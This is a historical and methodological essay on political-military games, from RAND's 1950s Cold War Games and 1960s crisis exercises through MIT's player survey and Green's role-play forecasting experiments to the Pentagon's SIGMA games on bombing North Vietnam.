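# Political-military games: from RAND's Cold War exercises to exercises on advanced AI

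## The game RAND built in the 1950s

A political-military game is an exercise in which teams of people play governments, or other actors, in an invented crisis. Play starts from a scenario, a written description of the world and the crisis. Each team decides on an action, called a move, and submits it to a control team. The control team runs the game and plays every actor that has no team of its own. It also rules on whether each move is possible and what follows from it, which is called adjudication. The other teams react, the control team rules again, and the crisis develops without a script. After play, the teams reveal in a debrief what they were trying to do.

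The political-military game took shape between 1954 and 1956 at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation in Santa Monica, California, funded by the US Air Force. Herbert Goldhamer and Hans Speier of RAND's Social Science Division led the work and described it to outsiders in *Some Observations on Political Gaming* (1959). Some writers prefer the name "free-form game". *On Free-Form Gaming* (Jones, 1985) explains that the political-military label comes from the method's first and still most common use.

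The nearest relative of RAND's game is the battlefield wargame. The political scientist Lincoln Bloomfield (1959) wrote in *Political Gaming* that wargames had mostly dealt with tactics, were usually decided by material factors, and customarily ended with a victor and a vanquished. In a political game, the main factors are human and hard to count, and victory "is not a very meaningful concept". One branch of wargaming is closer to the political game. In the 1870s, Prussian officers who were tired of thick rulebooks began to let a referee direct the game instead. Bessner (2013), in *The Night Watchman*, a study of Speier's career, places RAND's game in this "free" tradition. In free play, the players have no fixed list of moves, and no table settles the consequences in advance.

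Political-military games are different from game theory, which is the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. A game theorist writes down the options and payoffs and calculates, without needing people to play the countries involved. Tabletop exercises do have people talk through an invented crisis, but often as a single team, with no live opponent trying to get the better of them.

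Germany and Japan both tried political games before RAND did. According to Bloomfield, the Wehrmacht Academy began holding yearly games in the early 1930s with officers, politicians, businessmen and the propaganda ministry, including one about dealing with Poland without provoking France, Czechoslovakia or the League of Nations. In the summer of 1941, Japan's Institute for Total War Research gamed the coming attack on the United States.

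### Two games with one name

RAND's mathematicians created its first "Cold War Game", with Alexander Mood, Olaf Helmer and J. O'Connell as the main designers. Emery (2021) reconstructed the game from RAND's archives in *Moral Choices Without Moral Language*. The players jointly managed nineteen countries over two weeks. Each country had a simple economy of five commodities, which the players could trade. They could also negotiate alliances, take control of countries, use underground organisations to start strikes or overthrow governments, acquire foreign bases, and fight with conventional or atomic weapons.

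A table fixed what a hydrogen bomb did to the country it hit:

| Level of effect | When it applied | Capital lost | Population lost | Military lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nobody had hit the attacker that year, or the target the year before | 50% | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | Otherwise | 30% | 15% | 15% |
| 3 | All cases | 60% | 40% | 30% |

In the year after an attack, a quarter of the surviving workforce, which the game called the "effective population," went into emergency service. If several attacks struck in one year, the players applied only the largest loss, so a second identical bomb caused the victim no further loss.

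Helmer wanted a game that could make predictions. If one player followed a prescribed American strategy and the others reacted as real countries would, the outcome should show where that strategy led. Mood also hoped to test war plans scientifically, which meant replaying the game with one thing changed, and so the rules had to be fixed. Helmer thought political experts could help set up the model and supply its numbers, but should not exercise "intuitive judgment" once it was running. The person at the board was "something like an analogue computer". Robert Specht, another RAND mathematician, saw that a realistic game quickly became too complex to repeat, while simplifying it enough to repeat left it too simple to resemble a real situation.

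The Social Science Division attacked the game as unrealistic, and Helmer called these critics "vociferous". The only political scientist among the players complained that the game left no room for real political action. Even the laboratory that hosted the game objected that players could look at one another's boards, which governments cannot do, and that the referees therefore could not control who knew what.

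Helmer replied that nobody had aimed at detailed realism. He also argued that if international politics is a struggle for power, a game full of alliances, threats, bribes and subversion had plenty of politics in it. The second reply is somewhat persuasive. The first is hard to reconcile with Helmer's own purpose, because a game meant to predict the results of a real strategy needs countries that react like real ones, at least in the respects that decide the outcome.

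The social scientists had a deeper complaint. According to Emery, it was that the mathematicians still relied on judgment but had hidden it in the game's variables. In the bomb table, for example, somebody had to choose the figure of 30 percent of the population, because nobody had ever observed a war fought with hydrogen bombs. Players could not then dispute that figure.

According to Bessner, Speier found game theory useful but thought that its insights alone were "nonsense", because they left out the history and institutions within which policymakers decide. Speier had seen some of these influences firsthand in wartime government agencies, and Goldhamer had seen them at the Korean armistice talks. The two were unaware of the German and Japanese games, and Bessner traces their idea for the game to Speier's mentor, the sociologist Karl Mannheim, who had proposed in the 1920s to teach democratic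 politics by recreating its heated atmosphere in the classroom.

The social scientists built a rival to the mathematicians' game and gave it the same name. Bloomfield wrote in 1959 that RAND's experimenters tried to quantify political factors and soon gave up. In Emery's archival account, however, the mathematicians never conceded, and Helmer came away more hopeful about a formal model of world politics.

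### Four rounds, and who played

Goldhamer had sketched the alternative in a 1954 paper, "Toward a Cold War Game". Experts on the United States, the Soviet Union and several European countries would act as members of those countries' executive branches, using their judgment throughout. The pace would be deliberately slow. The aim, as Emery quotes the paper, was "to clarify by discussion the intellectual issues raised in the course of the play".

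The division played four rounds between February 1955 and April 1956. The first two lasted a few days each and were mostly for working out the design. The third took four weeks in the summer of 1955, and a dozen RAND staff members spent about half their time on it. The fourth took up April 1956, and the players did almost nothing else. Unlike the mathematicians' game, none of the rounds ended in nuclear war.

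Three senior foreign service officers from the State Department joined the fourth round, which had US, Soviet and Western European teams of three players each. Speier, Andrew Marshall of RAND and Albert Franklin of the State Department's Foreign Service Institute formed the control team, whose members RAND called referees. Players could take questions beyond their knowledge to a group of consultants that included three economists and two physicists, one of them Herman Kahn, who later became famous for writing about nuclear war. Goldhamer and Speier noted that all the players had spent time in the country they represented and knew many members of its ruling groups.

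The early rounds started from the current world situation, and real events kept disrupting them. A presidential statement or a Soviet announcement could make a move obsolete while the players were still discussing it. RAND therefore set the later rounds in the near future.

### How a move worked

Marshall and Paul Kecskemeti, another member of the division, wrote sixteen rules for the game, which Emery prints in full. Almost all of them govern who hands which paper to whom and when, rather than what a country can do in the world.

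A team began a move by writing down what its government decided or did, dating the paper and giving it to the control team. It could add its reasons and the results it expected. The rules made these additions optional unless the control team demanded them, but Bessner describes written justification as compulsory, so practice may have been stricter than the rules. Bloomfield, who later ran similar games at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), also wanted teams to write down their goals and forecast before play began, so that the debrief could draw on a written record instead of memory alone.

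The control team then rules on whether the move is feasible. Each team plays the top executive of its country, and a move is feasible if that executive would be free to make it, judged mainly by the legal limits on the office. A foolish move can still be feasible. Goldhamer's paper also ruled out weapons and technologies that the country did not possess. The team can argue its case, but if it loses, it must amend the move or pass. Only feasible moves enter the record. The control team can criticise the team's stated reasons and expectations in the same way.

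The team also said who should and should not learn of the move and the motive behind it. The control team could overrule these wishes or later change who was told. According to Emery, it could leak part of a move to an opponent or pass on false information. This was a response to the open boards of the mathematicians' game, and it gave the control team a great deal of power over what each government believed.

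The control team chose which team moved first. According to the rules, this choice was important because the first team to move took the initiative and forced the others to react. The rules describe one version in which the United States opened and another in which the Soviet Union did. After the opening move, each team either asked to move or passed, and a team that passed might have to explain why.

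A nature team introduced events that no government controls, such as an invention, a famine, a riot or the death of an important person. It took its turns on the same footing as the governments. Goldhamer wrote that without it "reality would be reduced to government initiated action", while Bloomfield described its job as "stirring up the mud when things got slow". These are different purposes, and an event added only because the game is slow does less to test players' plans than one they might really have to face. In practice the control team sometimes played nature, and the fourth round's list of players names nobody who did only that.

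After a sequence of moves ended, the control team could restart the game from the date of an earlier move, with a different move or different consequences. This was the closest the game came to a controlled experiment, though not very close, because the players remembered the first run. The game ended when the players agreed to stop or the control team decided they should. Everyone then went over the moves and evaluated the strategies in a debrief.

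### Predicted play and best play

Under the rules, a team could play its government either as it thought that government would most likely act or as an ideally intelligent executive would. RAND ended up using both approaches at once. Every team except the American one took the first, which Goldhamer and Speier called "predicted strategy". The US team could do whatever it judged best, without having to follow any administration's policy or worry much about domestic opposition.

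The asymmetry makes sense if the purpose is to try out American strategies. Suppose the United States makes a bold offer. If the Soviet team replies with whatever its members consider clever, an American planner learns how clever those three people are. If they reply as they believe the Soviet leadership would, the planner learns something about the offer, provided they are right about the leadership. Bloomfield doubted that anyone could count on this, since "culture-bound Americans" might not react like people shaped by very different societies. The American team also had no Congress to deal with, so a strategy that worked in the game might not be one a president could carry out.

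### The Soviet team makes peace

In one of the RAND games, the Soviet team decided to keep modernising its forces while conducting a "peaceful" foreign policy. It pressed forward on economic, cultural and political fronts and avoided anything sensationally aggressive. Emery reports the policy and its effects but not the papers that conveyed it, so any account of the steps in between must be partly invented.

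Suppose the Soviet team's written move offers trade credits and cultural exchanges to Western Europe while continuing its missile programme. Under reasons and expectations, the team writes that European parliaments will find it harder to vote for military budgets. The control team asks whether the Soviet economy can bear both the credits and the missiles, hears the argument and rules the move feasible. The Soviet team wants the credits made public and the missiles kept secret. The control team announces the credits and gives the US team, but not the Europeans, a partial report on the missiles. The nature team then has a French minister die, which preoccupies the French government for a while.

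The policy strained the Western alliance. The NATO countries would not make heavy budget commitments until someone convinced them that the weapons and tactics would make sense in the future. The American and European players began to question the "whole strategic concept for war in Europe". They worried about Soviet missiles and how hard they would be to defend against, and they became more aware of how many Europeans an atomic war would kill. The French team was especially difficult for the Americans. Joseph Goldsen, who played on the US team in the fourth round and wrote RAND's assessment of it, thought the game reproduced the shakiness of the alliance "almost all too well".

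In the remaining steps of this example, the control team could go back to the date of the Soviet offer and have the United States propose a new arms plan before the budget quarrel starts. In the debrief, the players would compare the Soviet team's sheet of expectations with what NATO did, and could ask whether the team had foreseen the split or been lucky.

In the fourth round, three RAND employees played all of Western Europe, so a quarrel within NATO in that game mainly reflected their opinion of how Europeans would behave. It was an informed opinion, but the game did not test it. While trying to repair the alliance, the participants worked out the conditions under which the United States might offer to share nuclear weapons and the Europeans might accept. They judged this analysis one of the most useful products of the game. It came out of the discussion, which is where Goldhamer had said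 in 1954 to look for results.

### What its designers claimed, and where it went

By 1959 the claims for the game had grown. Goldhamer and Speier discussed its value for teaching, for testing a strategy before it was tried in practice, and for finding problems for further research. The second use went beyond the 1954 paper, which had expressly not promised a quick and effective test of Cold War strategies. Goldhamer and Speier also thought the game brought together specialities that were usually kept separate. They wrote that it gave players "new insight into the pressures, the uncertainties, and the moral and intellectual difficulties" of foreign policy, which they attributed partly to how seriously the players took their roles. These were the designers' own assessments of a game they had played mostly with colleagues. Bloomfield, an enthusiast, thought the clearest successes were in teaching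 and called the value for policy planning "considerably more controversial".

RAND eventually decided that the game kept its analysts away from other work for too long, but by then the game had spread. One of the State Department's players in the fourth round was so impressed that by 1958 the department was looking into the method for training diplomats. That year Bloomfield, with help from Kecskemeti, held a three-day game for senior scholars and officials at MIT, with ten teams and a coup in Poland. Henry Rowen, a former RAND researcher, brought a later MIT game to the Defense Department's attention, and the Pentagon's Joint War Games Agency adopted the method. In September 1961 the agency began two games on the Berlin crisis then under way. The economist Thomas Schelling wrote the scenario, and the players included Henry Kissinger and McGeorge Bundy. Bessner records that an aide briefed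 President Kennedy on the outcome.

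## How the design of a game shapes its outcome

In the early 1960s RAND ran a new series of political-military games for the US Air Force on crises in Europe. Averch and Lavin described three of them in *Simulation of Decisionmaking in Crises* (1964) and openly acknowledged how much of the play came from the way RAND had set up the games.

The scenarios were set a few years ahead, between 1966 and 1969. An American team faced a Soviet team, and either could escalate the crisis to a limited war, with conventional or tactical nuclear weapons, or to a general war. Three or four people spent two to four weeks preparing and running each game. The participants included Daniel Ellsberg, then a RAND analyst, and Olaf Helmer, who in the 1950s had wanted to keep players' judgment out of such games.

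### Three designs for a crisis

The North Flank Exercise ran for two afternoons in a row, which let RAND use people who could not have spared a week. One team of five played the United States and Norway, another played the Soviet Union, and the control team played everyone else. The teams met separately for about an hour to make plans. Then everyone gathered in one room, and both teams explained their plans openly. The control team ruled on what would have happened and sent the two teams away to plan again.

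An hour was too short for five people to agree, and the team leaders were reluctant to impose a position. The open seminar had the same fault as the open boards in the mathematicians' game, because each side went back to its secret planning knowing what the other had in mind. The game also could not adequately represent negotiation. Averch and Lavin were most troubled that the exercise drifted into assessing how well military forces would perform, without showing how that performance would affect a president's decisions.

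For the Central Front Exercise, RAND kept the teams apart and gave them five mornings to play. Each captain now had to produce a single decision, usually by a vote. A member of the control team sat in each room, noted the arguments, including those that lost, and spoke for that team's allies. The teams could send each other diplomatic messages, which the control team could block.

This resolved the worst of the confusion but caused other problems. Players still had too little time to look things up or consult experts. Both teams planned at the same time for the same future period, and the control team then worked out how the two plans would interact. Players objected that if the game's calendar jumped forward by more than a little, they would have changed their plans in the meantime, as a real government does when news comes in.

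In the South Flank Exercise, the teams met on alternate mornings over two weeks, so each could respond to what the other had planned and had time for research between sessions. RAND also split the American team into a political section, with a president and a secretary of state, and a military section, with a secretary of defense and a chief of staff. The political section had the final say. The two sections could communicate only through written messages, which the control team screened, or in a formal meeting between one member of each, with the control team present.

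Averch and Lavin liked this design best. Its main weakness was the separation between the military and political sections of the American team. The military section learned about the Soviet side only from the control team and the political section, and the political section could not get military facts quickly. The Soviet team had no assigned roles, which Averch and Lavin thought made its decisions worse.

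The crisis, the timetable and some of the players changed together from game to game, so nobody can say how the North Flank crisis would have gone under the South Flank rules. Still, the teams behaved in much the same way in all three games, which suggests that the cause was something the games had in common rather than the features RAND kept changing. Possible explanations include the European setting and each side's reliance on the control team for almost everything it learned about the rest of the world.

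### The country that did not answer

The control team knew both sides' plans. If it had a country such as East Germany take a firm position, it would be steering the crisis with knowledge that no East German government could have had. Averch and Lavin thought the control team could reasonably describe an important country only as silent or wavering. They recommended much the same for public opinion, which the control team could report as divided or waiting to see.

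Players drew conclusions even from such neutral-sounding answers. In the South Flank Exercise, the American team sent a diplomatic note to a country whose position mattered a great deal and got no reply. The Americans read something into the silence and took actions they might not otherwise have taken. When the Soviet team heard that the same country was wavering in its loyalties, it told the control team that it was willing to yield to the American terms.

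That could have ended the crisis, but the control team wanted the exercise to continue, so it changed what the third country did. Both teams' inferences turned out to be wrong, but Averch and Lavin wrote that they were wrong "only because of CONTROL moves after the fact."

Real governments also misread third countries, but those countries have actual intentions. The third country in this game had none until the control team supplied them, so the debrief could hardly teach the players that they had judged its intentions badly. The record is also misleading about how hard such crises are to end, because one side had been ready to settle and the crisis went on partly because the control team wanted to keep playing.

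Averch and Lavin thought the control team could legitimately use smaller countries to manipulate the contest between the two teams when time and staff were short. But they admitted that this kept both teams from influencing those countries through their interests, which is a large part of crisis management.

They considered adding more teams but decided that the work of sequencing moves and passing messages would grow too fast. A simpler option was to wait until one country's choice became decisive and only then create a team for it, with limited information. The control team could also call in a specialist on that country and follow the specialist's judgment. Either approach would have helped in the South Flank game, because someone other than the people running the exercise would have decided what the country without a team wanted.

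### Why restraint looked weak

A government in a real crisis can send its ambassador to talk privately, or use a go-between whose words it can later disown. The RAND teams had formal notes and a "hot line", both of which went through the control team. With so few ways to find out what the other side meant, players tended to read a diplomatic note without a military move behind it as a sign of weakness, and sometimes they were right. Teams that waited also often lost options they wanted to keep.

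So the teams sent their notes together with military action. This solved one problem but made another worse, because the firmer the note and the bigger the deployment, the more convinced the other team became that its opponent was willing to escalate, a belief it had few ways to check.

The American players argued about escalation more than about anything else. Some wanted to add as little pressure as possible each time, which would test Soviet intentions at little risk and leave the other side room to back down. Others replied that small steps were predictable, and that the Soviet team, with the stronger local forces, could match every one of them. They preferred large jumps, whose consequences the Soviet team could not calculate. The players compromised by agreeing to take small steps at low levels of violence, and large ones later if the small ones failed.

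The Soviet team matched the American team's early steps. Averch and Lavin attributed this partly to the players' difficulty in simulating the values of Soviet leaders. Answering in kind is easy because it requires no theory of what the opponent will do next. After a few rounds, the American team decided that more low-level pressure was pointless and sharply increased the violence without testing Soviet intentions any further. Yet the Soviet team was typically willing to settle for minimal political gains. Better communication might have revealed this, although the American team also refused to negotiate until the previous situation was restored.

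Averch and Lavin compared the games with history to separate the effects of the design from those of the situation. They thought teams in the games answered in kind more often than governments did in real crises. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, for example, the Soviet Union could have responded to American pressure by putting pressure on Berlin, but did not. The teams also refused to offer each other a face-saving way out. This was not obviously an effect of the design, because the United States did not appear to offer one over Cuba either.

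They concluded that real escalation might be much slower than in the games. They would not say that it would stop at a lower level, because both superpowers had vital interests in Europe. The games could not show how high a real crisis would go. The claim about speed is better supported, since they could name the diplomatic options missing from the games.

### Did realism keep the peace?

In *Moral Choices Without Moral Language*, Emery defends a more hopeful view, drawn from the RAND games of the 1950s, that playing a crisis makes people careful. The argument starts from the difference between RAND's two Cold War Games. The mathematicians' game went nuclear several times, while the social scientists' game never did. According to the minutes of a RAND meeting in May 1954, the United States and the Soviet Union opened one round of the mathematicians' game by attacking each other with hydrogen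 bombs, and the third player, an invented Middle Eastern power, then occupied them both. The final round covered about two years and ended in atomic war.

Emery attributes the restraint to the realism of the social scientists' games, which made players feel that their decisions could kill people. This feeling engaged their moral intuitions, although the surviving records contain no explicit moral argument. The mathematicians' players, by contrast, saw only percentages. The best evidence is a 1958 summary by W. P. Davison of RAND, who wrote that participants acquired "a sense of crushing responsibility". People who had called for bold policies in print or in the classroom became as cautious as the leaders they had criticised.

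Fear of retaliation is a simpler explanation. Emery argues that it cannot be enough, because it should have restrained the players in both games, but the two games did not make retaliation equally frightening. Under the mathematicians' bomb table, a country did more damage if it had not yet been hit that year, so a victim that struck back apparently destroyed only half the share of population and forces that a first strike did. The table's line for "all cases" is unexplained, and the table dates from 1955, so it may not have applied to the round in the 1954 minutes. If this reading is right, though, the rules rewarded striking first, and a player could start a nuclear war out of self-interest.

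The games also differed in other ways. The mathematicians' players ran their countries jointly, so none of them had one particular nation's fate to worry about. Most of the social scientists' teams were playing "predicted strategy", and no government had used a nuclear weapon since 1945, so a team could have held back simply because it was following its instructions. Nothing suggests that the social scientists' referees used their powers to prevent a nuclear war, but the South Flank Exercise shows how much a control team can change the course of a crisis. The Soviet team's "peaceful" policy also gave the players little occasion to use nuclear weapons.

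Any of these could have kept the peace even if the players' emotions had no effect. Emery concedes that it is uncertain why the players in the mathematicians' game used nuclear weapons so readily, and mentions that they may have been deliberately testing the game's limits. RAND recorded their play but no longer had a machine that could read the recordings.

Averch and Lavin's games are also hard to reconcile with the theory. They escalated quickly even though they had free play, detailed scenarios and knowledgeable players who relied on their own judgment, which is most of what Emery means by realism. Two afternoons may have been too short for players to become absorbed, but that explanation fits the South Flank Exercise less well, because it lasted two weeks. Davison's account is good evidence that players felt responsible, but not that this feeling decided the outcome.

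### Twenty-six games and two nuclear wars

*Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?* (Pauly 2018) examines the records of 26 American political-military games played between 1958 and 1972. Many of the players were senior officials or officers. They used nuclear weapons in only two games, both times when American troops were facing serious defeat, and they regretted doing so.

Pauly searched the records for the reasons players gave for holding back. Ludvik (2019), in *Article Review 120*, an assessment of the study, sets out the count:

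| Reason players gave | Games in which it appears |
|---|---|
| Deterrence: the other side might retaliate | 12 |
| Practicality: nuclear weapons were not militarily useful | 9 |
| Reputation: use would damage the country's or the leaders' standing | 8 |
| Ethics: use would be wrong | 3 |
| Precedent: use would make later use more likely | 1 |

A game could involve several reasons for not using nuclear weapons. Deterrence was the only reason in five games, and practicality was the only reason in one. Reputation, ethics and precedent never appeared alone, so Ludvik doubts that the records can show whether any of them would have been enough. Ludvik also finds about a quarter of Pauly's classifications debatable. In a 1972 game called EPSILON, for instance, players said that nuclear weapons had no real role in the limited fighting they faced, and also that using any might escalate the conflict.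 Pauly counted this as deterrence, although the first point sounds more like practicality.

The significance of the players' restraint depends heavily on the scenarios, which the study's appendix barely describes. It lists the earliest game only as a "Poland crisis". If that crisis resembled the Soviet invasion of Hungary in 1956, in which NATO did not intervene, it is no surprise that nobody used a nuclear weapon.

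A scenario can also assume from the start that nuclear weapons will be used. Michaels (2024), in *Politically unthinkable?*, argues that scenarios about nuclear use generally take the decision to use the weapons for granted and cover only what should happen next. A game that starts from such a scenario cannot show whether its players would have made that decision. The most telling case in Pauly's collection is therefore DETEX. Its designers had tried to make small nuclear weapons look attractive and low-risk, but the American players still could not see how using them would deter further attack.

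Emery reads the 26 games as support for the idea that play itself makes people cautious, and notes that about 65 percent of 77 participants in MIT's games reported "extreme" or "intense" emotional involvement. Most of the reasons in the table are practical, which fits that idea poorly. Emery answers that defence experts thought it unprofessional to talk about morality, so moral feelings influenced them without appearing in the record. That may be true, but it makes the theory very hard to test, because players' silence about ethics is no longer evidence against it.

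Pauly also found that elite players were much more cautious than others, such as the undergraduates who played similar games at Stanford in the 1960s. Students' choices may therefore be a poor guide to what officials would do. The finding does not show that the games made officials cautious, since they may already have been cautious before they played.

This restraint can be reconciled with the rapid escalation in Averch and Lavin's games. Pauly asked whether players used nuclear weapons, while Averch and Lavin described how fast teams escalated and did not report whether any of their three games reached nuclear use. A team can move quickly from diplomatic notes to fighting and still refuse the last step, where the fear of nuclear retaliation is strongest. Averch and Lavin's scenarios were also unusually dangerous, since all three put the United States at a military disadvantage in a place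 it had publicly promised to defend. The two games in which players did use nuclear weapons involved a similar situation. Averch and Lavin's players were mostly RAND analysts, who knew the subject well but did not carry the responsibilities of senior officials.

A game's design may affect its outcome even when the players are cautious. In the RAND crisis games, a team that wanted to calm things down could send a formal note, but its opponent was likely to take the note as a sign of weakness. Averch and Lavin proposed letting members of the two teams talk directly while the control team listened, which would have let a cautious player find out whether the other side wanted to stop too.

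## What players learn and how well games predict

Goldhamer and Speier were confident in 1959 that players learned a great deal from political-military games, but they were judging games they had invented. In late 1964 MIT's Center for International Studies, where Bloomfield had directed a series of these games since 1958, asked the players whether they had learned much. *A Survey Study of the M.I.T. Political-Military Gaming Experience* (Barringer and Whaley, 1965) reports their answers.

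### What MIT's players said

Of the 148 senior players in the nine MIT games, 82 replied to a survey, and 57 of those (69.5 percent) said they had learned something. Emery's figure of about 65 percent for extreme or intense involvement comes from the same survey.

The figure for learning is weaker evidence than it sounds, because it seems to include players who had learned only how games work. Barringer and Whaley asked players whether they could name anything striking they had learned about international relations, foreign policy planning, crisis management or gaming itself. On crisis management, 31 people could name something and 31 could not.

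Barringer and Whaley thought "sensitizing" was a better word than "learning", because players mostly came away more alert to things they already knew. They noted that most professions rated games highest for their own line of work: academics for teaching, the State Department for policy planning, and the Defense Department for training. The evidence for this pattern is thin, since only five people from the State Department gave ratings and the Defense Department group preferred training to planning by only 4.23 to 4.21.

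Those ratings ran from 0 ("valueless") to 6 ("uniquely valuable"). Players gave games 4.2 for discovering unanticipated policy options, 4.1 for discovering unanticipated outcomes, 3.7 for determining the likely effects of a US policy, and 3.4 for determining how other countries would react to it. The order makes sense. A team of Americans playing the Soviet Union can find a move that the US team missed, which is worth knowing about even if the real Soviet leaders would never make it. But a planner can learn how those leaders would react only if the team is right about them. Even so, 3.4 is above the middle of the scale, so players saw some value in games for this purpose.

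Of 79 players, 25 said they had acted more aggressively in the game than they would have expected to, and ten said less aggressively. Most noticed no difference. The answers about taking risks were almost the same. This bears on Emery's view that playing a crisis makes people careful, because the players who did notice a difference usually said they had been bolder.

### Did playing narrow their judgement?

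About 77 percent of the players thought that decision-makers who had played a similar crisis would see more options in a real one, and 4 percent thought they would see fewer. Critics of gaming, by contrast, worried that officials who had played a crisis would later treat a real one as a repeat of it.

Barringer and Whaley checked this with fourteen questions about events from the first eight games, such as a revolt in Iran or a renewed war between Israel and Egypt. Respondents picked the most likely outcome or US policy from a list. For each question, Barringer and Whaley compared the people who had played the game it came from with everyone else and found no significant differences. They concluded that playing does not restrict a person's choices in a similar crisis.

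The comparison cannot support that conclusion. "Everyone else" had played different MIT games, so it could not detect an effect of gaming in general. Each question compared between five and fourteen players of the relevant game with more than fifty others, so only a huge difference would have been detectable. The questions were also about what was likely to happen, so a person whose imagination had narrowed could choose the same answer as a person who had considered ten alternatives.

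Some answers do look like the effect the critics feared. In one game, a civil war in Angola set off a chain reaction across Africa. All eight of its players who answered thought such a chain reaction was likely, compared with 34 of the 62 others. Barringer and Whaley put the probability that this difference was due to chance at 15 percent, but their chi-square value of 5.41 corresponds to about 2 percent for a two-by-two table. In the Israeli case, five of seven players chose the US policy that their game had produced, compared with 13 of 56 others.

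With fourteen questions, one or two results like this could be luck. The Iran game also points the other way, since none of its eight players expected the joint American and Soviet intervention that had occurred in their game. So the data don't settle whether the critics' worry is justified. But if playing through a crisis had not changed what players thought about it, that would cast doubt on the claim that they had learned from it.

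The survey's independence is also questionable, because the same centre ran both the games and the survey. Bloomfield acknowledged the risk and said he had chosen investigators whose main interest was survey research, though one of them, Whaley, was then writing an article about the games with him. Barringer and Whaley acknowledged that they were "not tracing cause and effect". They collected opinions, and nobody tested whether the players made better decisions afterwards.

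### Events anticipated in play

Bloomfield collected some cases in which players anticipated real events. RAND's 1956 game included a small Soviet troop withdrawal from Germany, a serious split in NATO over using force against Nasser's Egypt, and rapid Soviet advances in technology. All three were in the newspapers soon afterwards. In 1958 some MIT students anticipated the revolt of French settlers and soldiers in Algeria, a move the umpires had questioned as implausible.

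These successes are hard to interpret because Bloomfield doesn't list the events in the same games that never happened in reality. A month of play by several government teams and a nature team produces many events, and some will come true even if the players have no foresight. A proper count would require writing down every forecast in advance, with a date and enough detail to tell whether it came true.

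Even if a game's predictions proved accurate, the game might not be the reason. RAND's players were specialists on the Soviet Union and NATO, and they might have foreseen the same things without playing. Bloomfield himself thought the greatest remaining uncertainty was about how well games predict. He suggested giving the same problem to a game, a conventional planning group and "one mad genius in a closet", and comparing the results.

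The Algerian case also illustrates a drawback of letting control teams reject or question moves they find implausible. This keeps a game sensible, but the most surprising correct forecasts are the most likely to be thrown out.

### Role-play against judgement

Forecasting researchers later made a similar comparison to Bloomfield's with much smaller exercises. Green (2002), in *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations*, used six real conflicts, most of them disputes over pay or business. Four came from earlier experiments by Scott Armstrong, in which role-players had been right 60 percent of the time on average, compared with 26 percent for random guessing.

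Most of the role-players were university students. Each read about one role and then about the conflict, and met the people playing the other roles. They talked until they reached a decision or ran out of time, usually within about an hour. Green counted the group's decision as its forecast. Other people, also mostly students, read about the conflict and picked the most likely decision from a list. Twenty-one game theorists received the same material by email and also picked from the list.

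Role-players matched the real decision 64 percent of the time, game theorists 37 percent and people using unaided judgement 28 percent. Random guessing would have matched it 27 percent of the time.

One of Armstrong's cases concerned a drug company's board, with nobody playing the customers it was in conflict with. Green later dropped it because it involved no interaction between opponents, and without it the game theorists did no better than chance. Other researchers suggested that the remaining conflicts might suit game theory badly. Green (2005), in *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, therefore added three of the kinds that game theorists had themselves tried to forecast. The combined results, as percentages of correct forecasts, were:

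| Conflict | Chance | Unaided judgement | Game theorists | Role-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch artists' protest over state support | 17 | 5 | 6 | 29 |
| American football players' pay | 25 | 13 | 29 | 60 |
| Selling appliances through supermarkets | 33 | 15 | 23 | 75 |
| Takeover of a telephone company | 25 | 29 | 0 | 40 |
| Steel company's investment decision | 33 | 35 | 22 | 59 |
| An employee's pay grievance | 25 | 35 | 43 | 60 |
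| Iraq and Syria over the Euphrates, 1975 | 33 | 51 | 75 | 90 |
| Nurses' pay dispute | 33 | 64 | 50 | 82 |
| Average | 28 | 31 | 31 | 62 |

Role-play gave the most accurate forecasts in all eight conflicts. But when Green asked 77 people interested in conflicts how accurate they expected each method to be, the median guess was 50 percent for game theorists and 40 percent for role-play. Game theorists who had more experience or spent longer on the task did no better than the others.

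These results are good, and they are the best evidence here that acting out a conflict can predict decisions better than thinking about it. The weaknesses are mostly in the comparison groups. Green contacted more than 500 game theorists to get 21 who would make forecasts, and he found no sign that they had built formal models, so the experiments tested their personal judgment more than the theory. Neither group consisted of specialists in the conflicts, whom a government would normally ask. For most of the conflicts, researchers also wrote the list of possible decisions after the real one was known, whereas a forecaster in a live crisis has to think of the options first.

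It is unclear how far these results carry over to political-military games. Each group in Green's experiments made one decision from a short list in one sitting, with no control team to rule on consequences. Most of the real conflicts ended in a negotiation or a meeting, which a few students in a room can imitate fairly directly. A political-military game depends heavily on things the players cannot act out, such as how much bombing a country will endure, so the control team has to decide them.

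Only the Euphrates dispute was between governments. Role-players had their best results on it, but so did the game theorists, and the role-play figure comes from just ten groups.

Green also tells a story about a New Zealand electricity company whose executives role-played the managers of rival generators before a new market opened. The executives ignored the behaviour in the role-play because it was so far from what they expected. One of the company's managers said the role-play had "already foretold the future, as we were to find out to our cost."

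### The Pentagon games Vietnam and bombing

The SIGMA games of 1964 are the best-known case of officials ignoring a game that turned out to be right. That spring, American planners were considering whether bombing North Vietnam would make it stop supporting the Viet Cong, the communist insurgents in the South. From 6 to 9 April, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's Joint War Games Agency tested the idea in SIGMA I-64. The archive record of the agency's *SIGMA I-64 Final Report* (1964) describes three teams of about fifteen people, two moves and free adjudication.

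Harold Ford, a CIA officer who took part, described the outcome in a declassified article, *The US Decision to Go Big in Vietnam*. The American team included some firm believers in air power, but North Vietnam suffered heavy damage and kept increasing its pressure on the South. Ford recalls that by the end the United States was left with two choices, to expand the war and risk bringing in China, or to begin backing down and lose credibility. General Curtis LeMay, the Air Force chief of staff, angrily claimed that the game was rigged. Senior officials played a second version in September, with a similarly depressing result.

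In *The Wargames That Prophesized America's Defeat in Vietnam*, Schneider and Ganz (2024) follow the series from 1962 to 1967 and find the same warning throughout, even though the scenario, rules and players changed. After the 1962 game, the communist team said it had aimed to win even if that took years, while the Americans seemed to be trying not to lose.

The warning came true, but that does not show that the games had established it. In an interview with the Hoover Institution (2024), Schneider said that the control team had to guess how much the Viet Cong could endure and how much political will each side had. Nobody could model these things, as critics inside the government pointed out. LeMay may have been wrong about the war, but it was fair to ask why the control team's estimate of bombing's effects was better than the Air Force's.

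The Hoover Institution has also credited the games with accurately predicting the dates when the bombing campaign would begin and the Marines would land at Da Nang. The bombing prediction is less impressive than it sounds because, according to Ford, officials at a White House meeting on 7 September 1964 had already agreed that air attacks would probably have to start early in the new year. Officials who played in the games that month could have taken the timing from their own plans.

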